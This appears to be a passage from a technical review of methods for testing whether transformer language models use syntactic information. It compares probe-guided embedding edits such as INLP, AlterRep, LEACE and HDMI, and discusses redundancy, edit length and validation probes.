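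*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) gives a clear example of edits that follow the 2021 method failing to detect information a model uses. The researchers trained a small transformer to compute a² − b² in modular arithmetic. Probes could read both a² and −b² from its embeddings with perfect accuracy. When the researchers used a different method to replace one of these values with another, the model gave the answer expected from the new value 98 or 99 per cent of the time, so it clearly used them. Edits guided by a probe always changed the probe's prediction as intended, but produced the expected answer only about 1 per cent of the time.

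This kind of failure seems to come from damage done by the edit rather than from a copy that the edit missed. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model on two tasks and edited a variable that it needed for only one of them. Its answers on the other task should have stayed the same, but only about 2 per cent did. If the model had been using a missed copy, it would have kept its original answers. The researchers concluded that the edits acted as adversarial examples, which fool the probe while destroying information that the model needs. A probe that reaches more of the embedding would not necessarily prevent such damage.

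## Other ways of editing every copy

Dropout encourages a single probe to use all the copies at once. Elazar and colleagues instead ran repeated rounds of removal on BERT, which can find the copies one after another because any copy the first classifier doesn't use is still available to the second.

### One classifier after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a property with two values, it works as follows.

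1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the embeddings z. Scale its weights to a vector w of length one.
2. Subtract from every embedding its component along w, which gives z′ = z − (wᵀz)w. The classifier's output, wᵀz′, is now zero for every embedding.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered embeddings and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

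A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors for which its output is zero. Each new direction is at right angles to all earlier ones, so later rounds never undo earlier rounds.

The noisy version of the two-copy example shows why repetition helps. Copy 1 contains a random error and copy 2 does not, so the best linear classifier ignores copy 1 and its direction is (0, 1). For a sentence with the embedding (1.2, 1), the first round leaves (1.2, 0). The second classifier can use only copy 1, so it learns (1, 0), and the second round leaves (0, 0).

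When the copies are identical, one round of training a classifier and removing its direction is usually enough. With identical copies, all natural embeddings lie on one line, so two copies can't be distinguished from a single code along that line. A classifier whose weights start at zero learns to weight both copies equally, and removing its direction erases the information from both. If uneven starting weights lead the classifier to use only one copy, the next round finds the other.

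Ravfogel and colleagues developed INLP to remove gender from word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3 per cent after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "she" and "he", left it at 80.7 per cent.

Every round also removes any other information that lies along the same direction. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. They retrained the final classifier on the altered vectors, which limits the loss of accuracy, but researchers who want to know what a model already uses cannot retrain it.

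### Pushing the embedding across each boundary

INLP deletes a property, so it cannot show how a model responds to one parse rather than another. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, adapted it for that purpose. Their method, AlterRep, runs INLP for m rounds and keeps the directions w₁ to wₘ. It then splits an embedding into its components along these directions and a remainder z_N, which it leaves alone. The two edited versions are

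z⁺ = z_N + γ Σ |wᵢᵀz| wᵢ

z⁻ = z_N − γ Σ |wᵢᵀz| wᵢ.

Because the directions are orthogonal, the i-th classifier's output for z⁺ is γ|wᵢᵀz|. Every classifier therefore assigns z⁺ to the positive class and z⁻ to the negative class. With γ = 1, a component on the wrong side moves to its mirror image across the boundary, so (1.2, 1) becomes (−1.2, −1). A gradient edit moves each copy according to its weight in the probe, but AlterRep flips each component separately, even one that would contribute little to a single probe.

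The experiments used eight directions and γ = 4, which would move the example to (−4.8, −4), well beyond any natural embedding. Other values of γ gave similar trends, but at γ = 8 the edits also caused some errors in control sentences, which they should not have affected.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The correct verb is "is", because its subject is "skater". A model that treated the blank as part of the relative clause, with "the officers", would give "are" a higher probability than "is". They trained the classifiers to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using only past-tense sentences so that the verbs would not reveal number. They then edited the embedding of the blank, one layer at a time.

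In BERT-base, the standard 12-layer version, edits towards "inside" at layers 5 to 8 raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. Edits towards "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little error to remove. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, these edits lowered it by up to 16 points. Random directions did not produce this pattern, and the edits had no significant effect when both nouns were singular or both were plural.

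Classifiers could tell inside from outside with more than 90 per cent accuracy at every layer, but the edits worked only in the middle layers. The null results in the other layers are as ambiguous as those in the question-answering model. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them, because they used linear classifiers to find the directions and BERT's later layers are not linear.

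With eight rounds, AlterRep leaves any information outside the eight directions unchanged, including any copy that a ninth round would have found. More rounds cover more copies, but the later directions are less related to the property, and after 768 rounds they would span the whole embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exhaustivity and selectivity.

### One edit for all the linear copies

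*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses a single projection to remove the direction between the means of the two gender groups. According to the paper, this hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the rest of the space less.

In the noisy example, the errors average out, so the group means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Removing the direction between them turns (1.2, 1) into (0.1, −0.1), which contains part of the random error but no information about the parse. INLP needed two rounds because an accurate classifier gives the noisy copy no weight, whereas the group means include it at full size. A high number of INLP rounds can therefore result from how the classifiers weight the copies, which is another reason not to read the counts for BERT's phrase boundaries as numbers of copies.

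*LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that erases a property from linear classifiers with the smallest possible average change to the embeddings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives it in the form

z′ = z − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (z − μ).

Here μ is the mean embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and Σ^{+1/2} is the (pseudo-)inverse of its square root. The formula first rescales the embeddings so that all directions vary equally and independently. P then picks out the part that varies with the property, and Σ^{1/2} returns this part to the original scale for subtraction. For a property with two values, P covers at most one direction, and the formula simplifies to

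z′ = z − c · wᵀ(z − μ) / wᵀc,

where w contains the weights of the best linear predictor and c contains the covariance of each coordinate with the property.

In the example, w is (0, 1) and c is (1, 1). LEACE reads the parse from the accurate copy alone but subtracts it from both, so (1.2, 1) becomes (0.2, 0) and only the error remains. Subtracting twice as much would swap the parse instead of erasing it, giving (−0.8, −1), the embedding of a sentence with the other parse and the same error.

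| Method | What happens to (1.2, 1) |
|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.2, 0) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) |
| Projection along the difference of means | (0.1, −0.1) |
| LEACE | (0.2, 0) |
| AlterRep, γ = 1 | (−1.2, −1) |
| LEACE with twice the subtraction | (−0.8, −1) |

Doubling the subtraction also works for the examples that caused trouble for dropout. If the copies have sizes 1 and 3, c is proportional to (1, 3) and the edit ends at (−1, −3). A copy spread over 100 coordinates and a copy in one coordinate both flip, because c is proportional to the natural size of the signal in each coordinate. An edit has to change every coordinate that carries information about the parse, including those to which a probe gives little weight because the parse is easier to read elsewhere.

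*LEACE* also has a version for cases where the researcher knows the property's value for each embedding. This version subtracts the part of the embedding that the known value predicts, and needs no classifier to read the value. It is less useful for the telescope sentence, because nobody knows in advance which parse the model encodes.

These linear methods suit properties that belong to one word and have a few values, such as being inside a relative clause. A distance probe instead predicts the distance between every pair of words, and the squared distances are not a linear function of the embeddings. To apply the linear methods to a parse, researchers would have to break it into simpler questions, such as whether "with" depends on "saw" or on "boy", and collect labelled sentences for each.

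### Codes that linear methods miss

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the embedding. This holds for the usual convex losses, such as the one logistic regression minimises. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score may still rank pairs of examples better than chance.

Information can also survive in non-linear form. Suppose a third coordinate r is +1 or −1 at random and a fourth equals r times the parse. Neither coordinate is correlated with the parse, nor is any weighted sum of them, so INLP and LEACE leave both unchanged. But their product is the parse, and a transformer layer could learn to compute it. Ravfogel and colleagues found non-linear information of this kind in their word vectors in 2020. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced a linear classifier to guessing, a small neural network still recovered gender with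 85.0 per cent accuracy.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends repeated removal to such codes. It trains a neural classifier with output f(z), the log-odds of one value against the other, and moves each embedding to

z′ = z − f(z) ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖².

For a linear classifier without a constant term, this is the same projection as in INLP. For a neural network, the gradient differs between embeddings, so they move in different directions. Repeating the process with new classifiers can uncover copies that the first one left out, whether or not they are linear. However, the step is exact only where the network is nearly linear, and even after many classifiers fail, one with a different design might still succeed.

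The guarantees apply to a whole collection of embeddings but may not hold for subsets of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. Similarly, an edit could hide an attachment across a treebank but leave it readable in sentences with a particular verb. Later layers also receive information about the verb, so they could use the attachment information left in those sentences.

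### Building the embedding from the structure

A different approach reverses the probe and predicts the embedding from the structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a sentence as a set of words, each with a role such as subject or verb. They give every word a vector fᵢ and every role a vector rᵢ, combine each pair in a table of products (fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ), add up the tables, and convert the sum into an embedding:

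E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Training adjusts all these vectors, along with W and b, to bring E as close as possible to the network's own representation. The researchers then replace that representation with E and check whether the network's behaviour changes. It changed little in their tests, which included seven large language models.

They edited sentences by changing a word's role. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", for example, they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A formula that has to reproduce the whole vector has a larger error if it leaves out a second copy, whereas a probe can ignore that copy and be just as accurate. If the formula still misses a small copy, replacing the entire vector at least prevents that copy from preserving the old structure.

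The formula covers only the roles the researchers choose, so a different analysis inside the network could be lost in the replacement. The example also turns one sentence into another with a different word order. The telescope sentence would be a harder test because its words and word order have to stay the same.

### Starting from the model's output

All of these methods first find the property and then test whether the model uses it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) instead looks for the encodings that BERT relies on to make a verb agree with its subject, which it calls functional encodings. It criticises studies that find an encoding of number without checking whether the model uses it.

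*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* uses a method without a probe, called hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI). It takes two possible next words, the one to which the model gives a higher probability (such as "is") and the one the edit should produce (such as "are").

1. Compute the margin, which is the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is".
2. Calculate the gradient of the margin with respect to the embedding z.
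3. Take a step along the gradient, z ← z + η∇(margin), and repeat. The experiments used 30 steps with η = 1.
4. Put the edited embedding back into the model.

HDMI deals with both causes of false negatives in the two-copy example. If the model reads only copy 1, the gradient for copy 2 is zero, so the edit changes only copy 1. If the model reads the maximum of the two copies, each step lowers whichever is currently larger, so repeated steps lower both. HDMI does not have to find unused copies.

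Subtracting the original word's score matters because an edit can raise the scores of both the original word and its replacement. At the last layer, each raw score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. If the weights for "is" were twice those for "are", an edit made only to raise the score of "are" would raise the score of "is" twice as much.

The researchers tested HDMI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They scored the edited embeddings with probes that had not been used to make the edits. Completeness measures how closely a probe's output matches the intended value after the edit, here the subject's grammatical number. Selectivity measures how little the output for another property changes, here the number of a nearby noun that is not the subject. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. FGSM and PGD, two of the comparison methods, follow a probe's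 gradient within a fixed distance of the original embedding, FGSM in one step and PGD in several. The table gives the scores for agreement sentences from Wikipedia.

| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
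| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The supplement gives different values for PGD on Pythia, but they are identical to the values for Llama, so they are probably a copying error. Without the subtracted score, HDMI's completeness on Llama fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while its selectivity stayed the same to two decimal places.

HDMI was not always the best method. On one set of sentences in which a word such as "who" stands in for a missing subject, its selectivity on Llama was only 0.47, and its reliability was 0.63, against 0.96 for FGSM. The comparison with AlterRep also depends on the settings, since these experiments used γ = 0.1 or 0.5, much weaker than the γ = 4 of the original work.

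### Why a changed answer is not enough

A drawback of HDMI is that the edit is designed to change the output. At the last layer, where the researchers made their edits unless they stated otherwise, the gradient is the weights for "are" minus the weights for "is", which is the same vector for every sentence. Each step raises the margin by η times the squared length of this vector, so enough steps will always make "are" more likely than "is", even in a model that had never represented the subject's number.

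The same problem would arise with the telescope sentence if an edit raised the score for an answer that starts with "the girl" above the score for "the boy". Suppose a model ignores both copies of the parse and answers from a third coordinate, which records who is more likely to own a telescope. The output's gradient with respect to the copies is zero, so the edit reverses the third coordinate. The answer changes even though the model did not use the parse. By contrast, Tucker and colleagues aimed their edits at the parse, so a changed answer was evidence about its role.

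The separate probes reduce this problem but don't solve it. Near the output, an embedding that encodes a plural subject usually also encodes that the model is about to produce a plural verb. A probe trained to predict the subject's number can use either, so a high completeness score at the last layer may mean only that the probe has detected the upcoming plural verb.

Researchers could combine the two kinds of method by following the output's gradient only within directions that carry the parse. In the example, such an edit could move the two copies but not the third coordinate, so the answer would change only if the model used one of the copies. The result would again depend on finding all the relevant directions.

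### Backup components in later layers

An edit can also fail because a later part of the network recomputes the missing result. Mueller groups the backup heads mentioned earlier with the "Hydra effect", a similar form of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023. Such backups differ from copies, which are information already present in the embeddings at the edited layer.

Mueller notes that all the information leaving a layer passes through its complete output vectors. If researchers edit every token's embedding at that layer, later layers can therefore rebuild the original parse only from what the edit left there.

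An edit may leave behind a copy that it missed, which a better probe could reach, as well as the words themselves and their order. BERT's lower layers derived a parse from the words and their order, and its higher layers might do so again and restore the model's original reading. Editing more of the copies would not prevent this. Repeating the edit at each of the following layers might, but it would disturb the network more.

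This kind of rebuilding should be easiest after an edit at an early layer, because many layers follow it. But Tucker and colleagues usually saw their largest effects in early layers, so rebuilding cannot have undone most of those edits. Rebuilding is probably a greater risk with INLP and LEACE, which delete the parse instead of replacing it.

This issue does not arise when no transformer layers follow the edit. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of brackets and trained a linear probe to read how many brackets were open. Singh then removed the probe's main direction from the final embeddings, which go straight to a linear output layer. The share of sequences the model handled without error fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

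Singh concludes that no alternative encoding made up for the loss. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a single mistake makes the whole sequence count as wrong. If its mistakes were independent, a model that was right at 90 per cent of positions would complete a sequence of 50 without error only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A second copy could therefore have preserved much of the model's accuracy at individual positions.

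### Information outside the edited embeddings

The limit on later layers applies only if the edit covers every token, and in several of these experiments it covered only some. In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues edited only the blank, so later layers could still use attention to get information from the other words about where the relative clause ended. This may be one reason their edits to early layers had little effect.

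Tucker and colleagues' question-answering edits left a similar gap because they did not change the question's embeddings. By the time of the edit, the embeddings of "Who had the telescope?" could already have contained information from the sentence about who had it. A probe trained and applied only on the ambiguous sentence could not have changed that information, with or without dropout.

The gap should matter more at deeper layers, where the question's representations have had more layers to take in information from the sentence. That fits the smaller effects there, although deeper edits also leave fewer layers for the new parse to influence the answer. The gap may also partly explain why the masked-word model responded in 2021 and the question-answering model did not, since masked-word prompts have no separate question.

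Researchers could check this by running the model on an unambiguous sentence, such as "The girl who had the telescope saw the boy", followed by the same question. They could then copy only the question's embeddings into the run on the ambiguous sentence. If the answer moved towards "the girl", those embeddings must have carried relevant information that the parse edits never reached, although that information might be the answer itself and not the parse.

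## Whether a larger effect is better evidence that the model uses syntax

Edits guided by dropout probes usually changed the output more than edits guided by standard probes. This larger effect is better evidence that the model uses syntax only if the dropout-guided edits changed information about the parse that the standard edits missed. But they may instead have moved the embeddings further, changed other properties along with the parse, or produced embeddings that the model would never compute from a real sentence.

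### The case for yes

Tucker and colleagues edited the embeddings to change the parse, without targeting a particular answer. Edits towards opposite parses still shifted the model's answers in opposite directions, and these were the directions expected from those parses. If the edits had only damaged the embeddings, most of the effect would have cancelled out in the difference between the answers after each edit.

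Dropout also increased the effects over a wide range of rates and in all five ambiguous suites for the masked-word and question-answering models, as the redundancy account had predicted. The effects increased even though dropout made the probes parse less accurately.

Opposite shifts alone would be weak evidence that the model uses syntax. A small step along any direction changes the output, and the same step backwards changes it by about the same amount the other way. A random direction and its reverse would therefore also shift the answer in opposite ways, but they would match the two parses only half the time. The stronger evidence is that the shifts regularly matched the parses. Chance is a poor explanation for that, though the five suites are not fully independent because they share two models and one treebank.

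### Longer edits at the same loss

Tucker and colleagues compared probes at the same counterfactual loss, but did not report the length of the edits. Edits that reach the same loss can differ greatly in length. For a linear probe with weights w, the shortest edit that changes the prediction by Δ has length Δ/‖w‖. Dropout shrinks the weights, so the same change in prediction requires a longer edit.

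This can increase the effect even when there is no redundancy. Suppose an embedding stores the parse once, as +1 or −1. A standard linear probe gives this coordinate a weight of 1, so editing the embedding towards each parse produces values 2 apart. With dropout, the best weight is 1 − α. At α = 0.4 the weight is 0.6, the edited values are 3.33 apart, and the effect on a model that uses the coordinate is two thirds larger. The table compares this case with the two-copy example.

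| Copies of the parse | Probe | Weights | Distance between the two edited embeddings | Effect on a model that reads copy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Standard | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One | Dropout, α = 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Two | Standard, using only copy 2 | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 0 |
| Two | Standard, using both | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Two | Dropout, α = 0.4 | (0.375, 0.375) | 3.77 | 2.67 |

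Some of the extra length is needed to exactly reverse two copies instead of one, as the fourth row shows. Only the further increase from 2.83 to 3.77 comes from the smaller weights.

Edit length could explain why the effects grew with higher dropout rates and with lower stopping values. This explanation fits the distance probes in the question-answering model especially well, because standard distance probes had already moved the answers slightly in the right direction, and a longer edit of the same kind would move them more. It fits the depth probes less well, because their standard versions gave noisy results on the coordination suite. Longer edits should have amplified that noise too, unless the noise hid a small real effect.

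The size of the increase is also hard to explain by length alone. In the layer 2 example, a dropout rate of 0.5 made the shift about ten times larger. With one copy and a linear probe, that rate would only double it. But the actual probes and the model's later layers are non-linear, so a moderate increase in length could have produced a disproportionately large shift.

Less accurate probes may also lengthen the edits. A distance probe's target covers every pair of words, including the 13 pairs in the telescope sentence whose distances are the same in both readings. If the probe gets some of these distances wrong, the edit has to correct them too. Edits towards each of the two parses would make similar corrections, which should largely cancel out in the causal effect. The distance between the two edited embeddings is therefore more informative than the distance of either from the original.

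Two further comparisons, both missing from the 2022 paper, would help. Comparing the edits with edits of the same length in random directions would show how much the output changes when an edit has nothing to do with syntax. Ravfogel and colleagues made a similar comparison for relative clauses in 2021. The edits could also be compared with ones guided by probes trained with weight decay. In the example with two equal copies, weight decay at λ = 0.667 gives exactly the same weights as dropout at α = 0.4. If edits guided by weight-decay probes were equally effective in practice, random masking would be unnecessary, though redundancy could still be the reason the edits worked.

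### Properties that go with the parse

A probe can use any feature that helps predict the treebank's parses, even if the feature is not part of a parse. Dropout encourages this, because a correlated feature is useful whenever the mask hides a better one.

Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is the parse, coded as +1 or −1, and the second is another property, coded the same way, that matches the parse in 80 per cent of sentences. The standard probe needs only the first coordinate, so its best weights are (1, 0). At α = 0.4, the dropout probe's best weights are about (0.54, 0.17). Now suppose a model ignores the parse and answers from the other property. Edits made with the standard probe correctly have no effect on its answers. Editing an embedding towards each parse with the dropout probe gives two results that differ by 1.04 in the second coordinate, about half the natural difference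 of 2 between the property's values. At α = 0.1, they differ by only 0.21.

This model does not use the parse, but it would show the same main results as the 2022 experiments. Its answers shift in opposite directions for opposite parses, each in the direction that matches the parse, and the shifts grow with dropout. The dropout probe's predictions are also less accurate than the standard probe's. Dropout makes the probe use more of the embedding, which can therefore create a false positive as well as remove a false negative.

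Noun number is one such property. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", the masked-word model may give "were" a higher probability because an edit has made something near the blank look plural, regardless of how the model parses the sentence. Number could also have contributed to the results on the agreement suite. Subjects and their verbs usually agree in number, so an edit that brings "cabinet" and "was" closer in the tree might also strengthen the signal that both are singular.

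Grammatical number is a poor explanation for the ambiguous question-answering suites, because the competing nouns are either both singular ("girl" and "boy") or both plural ("men" and "women"). Other properties could matter instead, such as word order, since nearby words are often linked in a parse. An edit that moves "with" closer to "saw" in the tree might also change the information about the position of "with" in the sentence. A model that chose the nearest noun would then respond to the edit.

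Tucker and colleagues did not measure grammatical number, word order or any other property before and after their edits, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the effect came from the parse itself.

### Embeddings the model never produces

An edit may also work by pushing the embedding outside the range that the model's later layers normally receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of editing methods often push embeddings outside this range. This can be harmless if the later layers ignore the directions in which the embedding moved, but it can also activate parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary input and happen to produce the expected output.

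In the two-copy example, copy 1 is always +1 or −1 in real sentences. Suppose a later layer contains a unit that switches on only when copy 1 falls below −1.2. The unit stays off for real sentences, but the dropout edit moves copy 1 to −1.33 and switches it on. If the unit pushes the model towards "the boy", the answer changes as expected, but through a mechanism the model never normally uses. The unit could equally push the model towards "the girl", so hidden mechanisms of this kind explain a large effect more easily than an effect that goes in the expected direction in suite after suite.

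Standard edits can also be unnatural when they change only one copy of the syntactic information. Dropout might make an edit more natural by changing the copies together, or less natural by changing them too much.

Tucker and colleagues suspected this problem only in the agreement suite, where some long edits had lowered the scores. They did not measure how far the edited embeddings were from natural ones. Such damage is harder to detect in the ambiguous suites, because both answers are acceptable and any increase in the difference between them looks like success.

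Measuring how far an altered embedding is from natural ones would not show whether the departure is harmful. The embedding may be far away in a direction that later layers ignore, or close but just past a threshold that changes how those layers behave. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers do not know which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so they cannot check a test for harmful departures against known cases.

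### Checking the edit with separate probes

Canby and colleagues developed a way to check what an edit has changed before looking at its effect on the output. They posted their study in 2024 and published it in December 2025. The scores below come from the February 2025 revision.

They used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the number of the subject ("boy") determines whether the verb should be "locks" or "lock". They edited the embedding of the blank to change the subject's number. The edit should not change the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"), because that number doesn't affect the verb.

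Canby and colleagues took their sentences from a collection of more than a million Wikipedia sentences. They used 40 per cent of their data to train the probes that guided the edits, another 40 per cent to train separate validation probes, and the rest for testing. They balanced the validation data so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated, because otherwise a probe for the subject's number could have relied partly on the other noun. They left the correlation in the data for the editing probes, since researchers often cannot remove it. In the final layer, the validation probes were 99.4 per cent accurate for the subject's number and 88.4 per cent for the other noun's.

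The validation probes supply the same three scores as in the HDMI comparison. For an edit that replaces one value with another,

completeness = 1 − δ(prediction after the edit, target).

Here δ is the total variation distance. For a property with two values, this is the difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to the same value. If an edit is meant to encode a plural subject and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.89, completeness is 0.89. For an edit that deletes the property, the target is an equal probability for each value, and the formula rescales the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

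For the other property, which should not change,

selectivity = 1 − δ(prediction after the edit, prediction before) / m,

where m is the largest change possible from the original prediction. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.36, it has changed by 0.54 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.4.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), so it is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is close to zero, so its reliability is too.

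The table gives the final-layer scores, with each method at its most reliable strength. AutoAttack combines several attacks on a probe, some of them gradient-based. RLACE deletes a small set of directions chosen to make the property hard for any linear classifier to read.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Replaces the value, non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
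| PGD | Replaces the value, non-linear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Replaces the value, non-linear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | Replaces the value, linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | Deletes the value, linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes the value, linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Edits made with the first three methods targeted the subject's number but also substantially changed the encoded number of another noun. This low selectivity shows that side effects on correlated properties are a practical problem.

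INLP and RLACE may have low completeness partly for a different reason. No real sentence has a subject without a number, so the validation probes had never received embeddings like the ones these methods produce. Canby and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain the low scores. If so, the scores are a less direct measure of how much information the edits left behind.

### Strong effects from unselective edits

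Across methods, more reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep had both the highest reliability and the most consistent effect. This pattern seems to support treating a larger effect as better evidence, but it did not hold for the strongest gradient edits.

When Canby and colleagues let FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack move each coordinate further, the edits became nearly complete and damaged BERT's accuracy as much as AlterRep did. But these edits were stronger than the most reliable ones and much less selective. The edits with the largest effects therefore isolated the subject's number less well than some weaker edits did.

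This matters for dropout probes because dropout can also make an edit stronger. Canby and colleagues did not test dropout, so their results don't include its completeness or selectivity. A useful comparison would plot completeness against selectivity for standard and dropout probes over a range of edit strengths. If dropout made edits more complete at the same selectivity, that would suggest it helps the probe find more of the target property. If both kinds of probe fell on the same curve, dropout would just be another way to strengthen the edit.

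The results for earlier layers are more encouraging. In layers 1 to 9, the gradient edits were the most reliable, and the best results in any layer came from PGD and FGSM at layer 4. Tucker and colleagues also used gradients and non-linear probes, usually saw their largest effects in early layers, and chose layer 4 for the agreement suite. AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. According to the project page for the published version, non-linear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones, so AlterRep's advantage may have shrunk or disappeared in the revision.

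These results support the general approach that Tucker and colleagues took in 2022, but they don't validate its particular edits. Tucker and colleagues edited the parse, which involves many words and distances, while Canby and colleagues edited the number of a subject, which has only two values. Tucker and colleagues also edited the embeddings of a whole sentence and let the loss determine the length of the edit, whereas Canby and colleagues edited one embedding within a fixed limit.

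Redundancy can also make a validation probe unreliable. If the probe reads only copy 2, the edit from (1, 1) to (1, −1) will appear complete, although copy 1 still holds the original parse. Training the validation probe on separate sentences does not prevent this. Several validation probes, each restricted to a different part of the embedding, would be more likely to detect a copy the edit missed.

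### Why probe accuracy does not settle the question

Checking whether models with more readable parses have better grammar might avoid these difficulties. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* made this comparison for 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using three syntax probes: Hewitt and Manning's distance probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the embedding, and a probe that predicts which word governs each word.

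The researchers measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each pair with only one acceptable sentence. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Probe accuracy did not significantly predict a model's overall BLiMP score for any of the three probes. For the distance probe, the p-value was 0.117 and the adjusted R² was 0.049, meaning that probe accuracy accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in models' scores after a correction for chance.

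The study also examined individual phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. Syntax probes gave significant results only for anaphor agreement, the match between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Even this result may not reflect syntax, because a control probe, trained to predict how similar two words are in meaning rather than how they are linked, also significantly predicted performance on one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

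The results for individual sentences were similar. On three of four difficult test sets, the distance probe's success at finding the link relevant to the test matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models, about as often as two unrelated coin tosses match.

These results don't show that the models ignore syntax. A probe's accuracy measures how easily it can recover a parse, and a model may make good use of a parse that is hard to recover. A strong correlation would not have shown that the models use syntax either, because something else might give better models both clearer parses and better grammar. The study made no interventions, and it did not include BERT.

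The overall result is also imprecise. An adjusted R² of 0.049 with 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. The data are therefore consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

Researchers could also use a control probe for edits, by training a dropout probe to predict a non-syntactic property and using it to edit the ambiguous sentences. If that probe's edits also had larger effects as the dropout rate rose, the increase would not be specific to syntax.

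### How much freedom a probe may have

The three-layer probes of 2022 could compute a parse in many ways. A probe that flexible can produce impressive results that reveal little about the model.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied an extreme version of this problem. They started with a proposed algorithm for a task and trained an alignment map, a reversible function, to find the algorithm's variables in a network's hidden state. To test the map, they converted the hidden state into these variables, replaced one with its value from another input, converted the result back into a hidden state, and compared the network's answer with the algorithm's.

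They proved that such a map exists for any network and any algorithm under certain conditions, if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The main conditions are that every input produces a different hidden state, that the hidden states at each layer can lead to every possible answer, and that the network solves the task. A complex enough map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the hidden state, finds the answer the algorithm would give, and returns a hidden state from which the network produces that answer.

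The experiments went further than the theorem and found such maps even for networks that could not do the task. One task was to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". With a complex enough map, language models with random weights gave the algorithm's answers after every replacement. Linear maps came close to this only when the model was fully trained.

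Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss information that the network stores in another form, but an unrestricted map can make almost any explanation appear to fit. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the information is stored linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

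The theorem does not apply directly to dropout probes. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network produce particular answers, while Tucker and colleagues trained their probes to predict parses and never used the question-answering model's answers. A dropout probe therefore cannot learn during training which changes would produce the desired answer.

The probe could still do some of the parsing itself. Suppose the embedding of "telescope" contains the word's identity but no parse. A flexible probe could learn that telescopes usually go with verbs of seeing and hats with people, and use this to predict the links. Editing the embedding towards the reading in which the boy has the telescope might then make "telescope" look more like "hat". The question-answering model could answer "the boy" because people wear hats, without using a stored parse.

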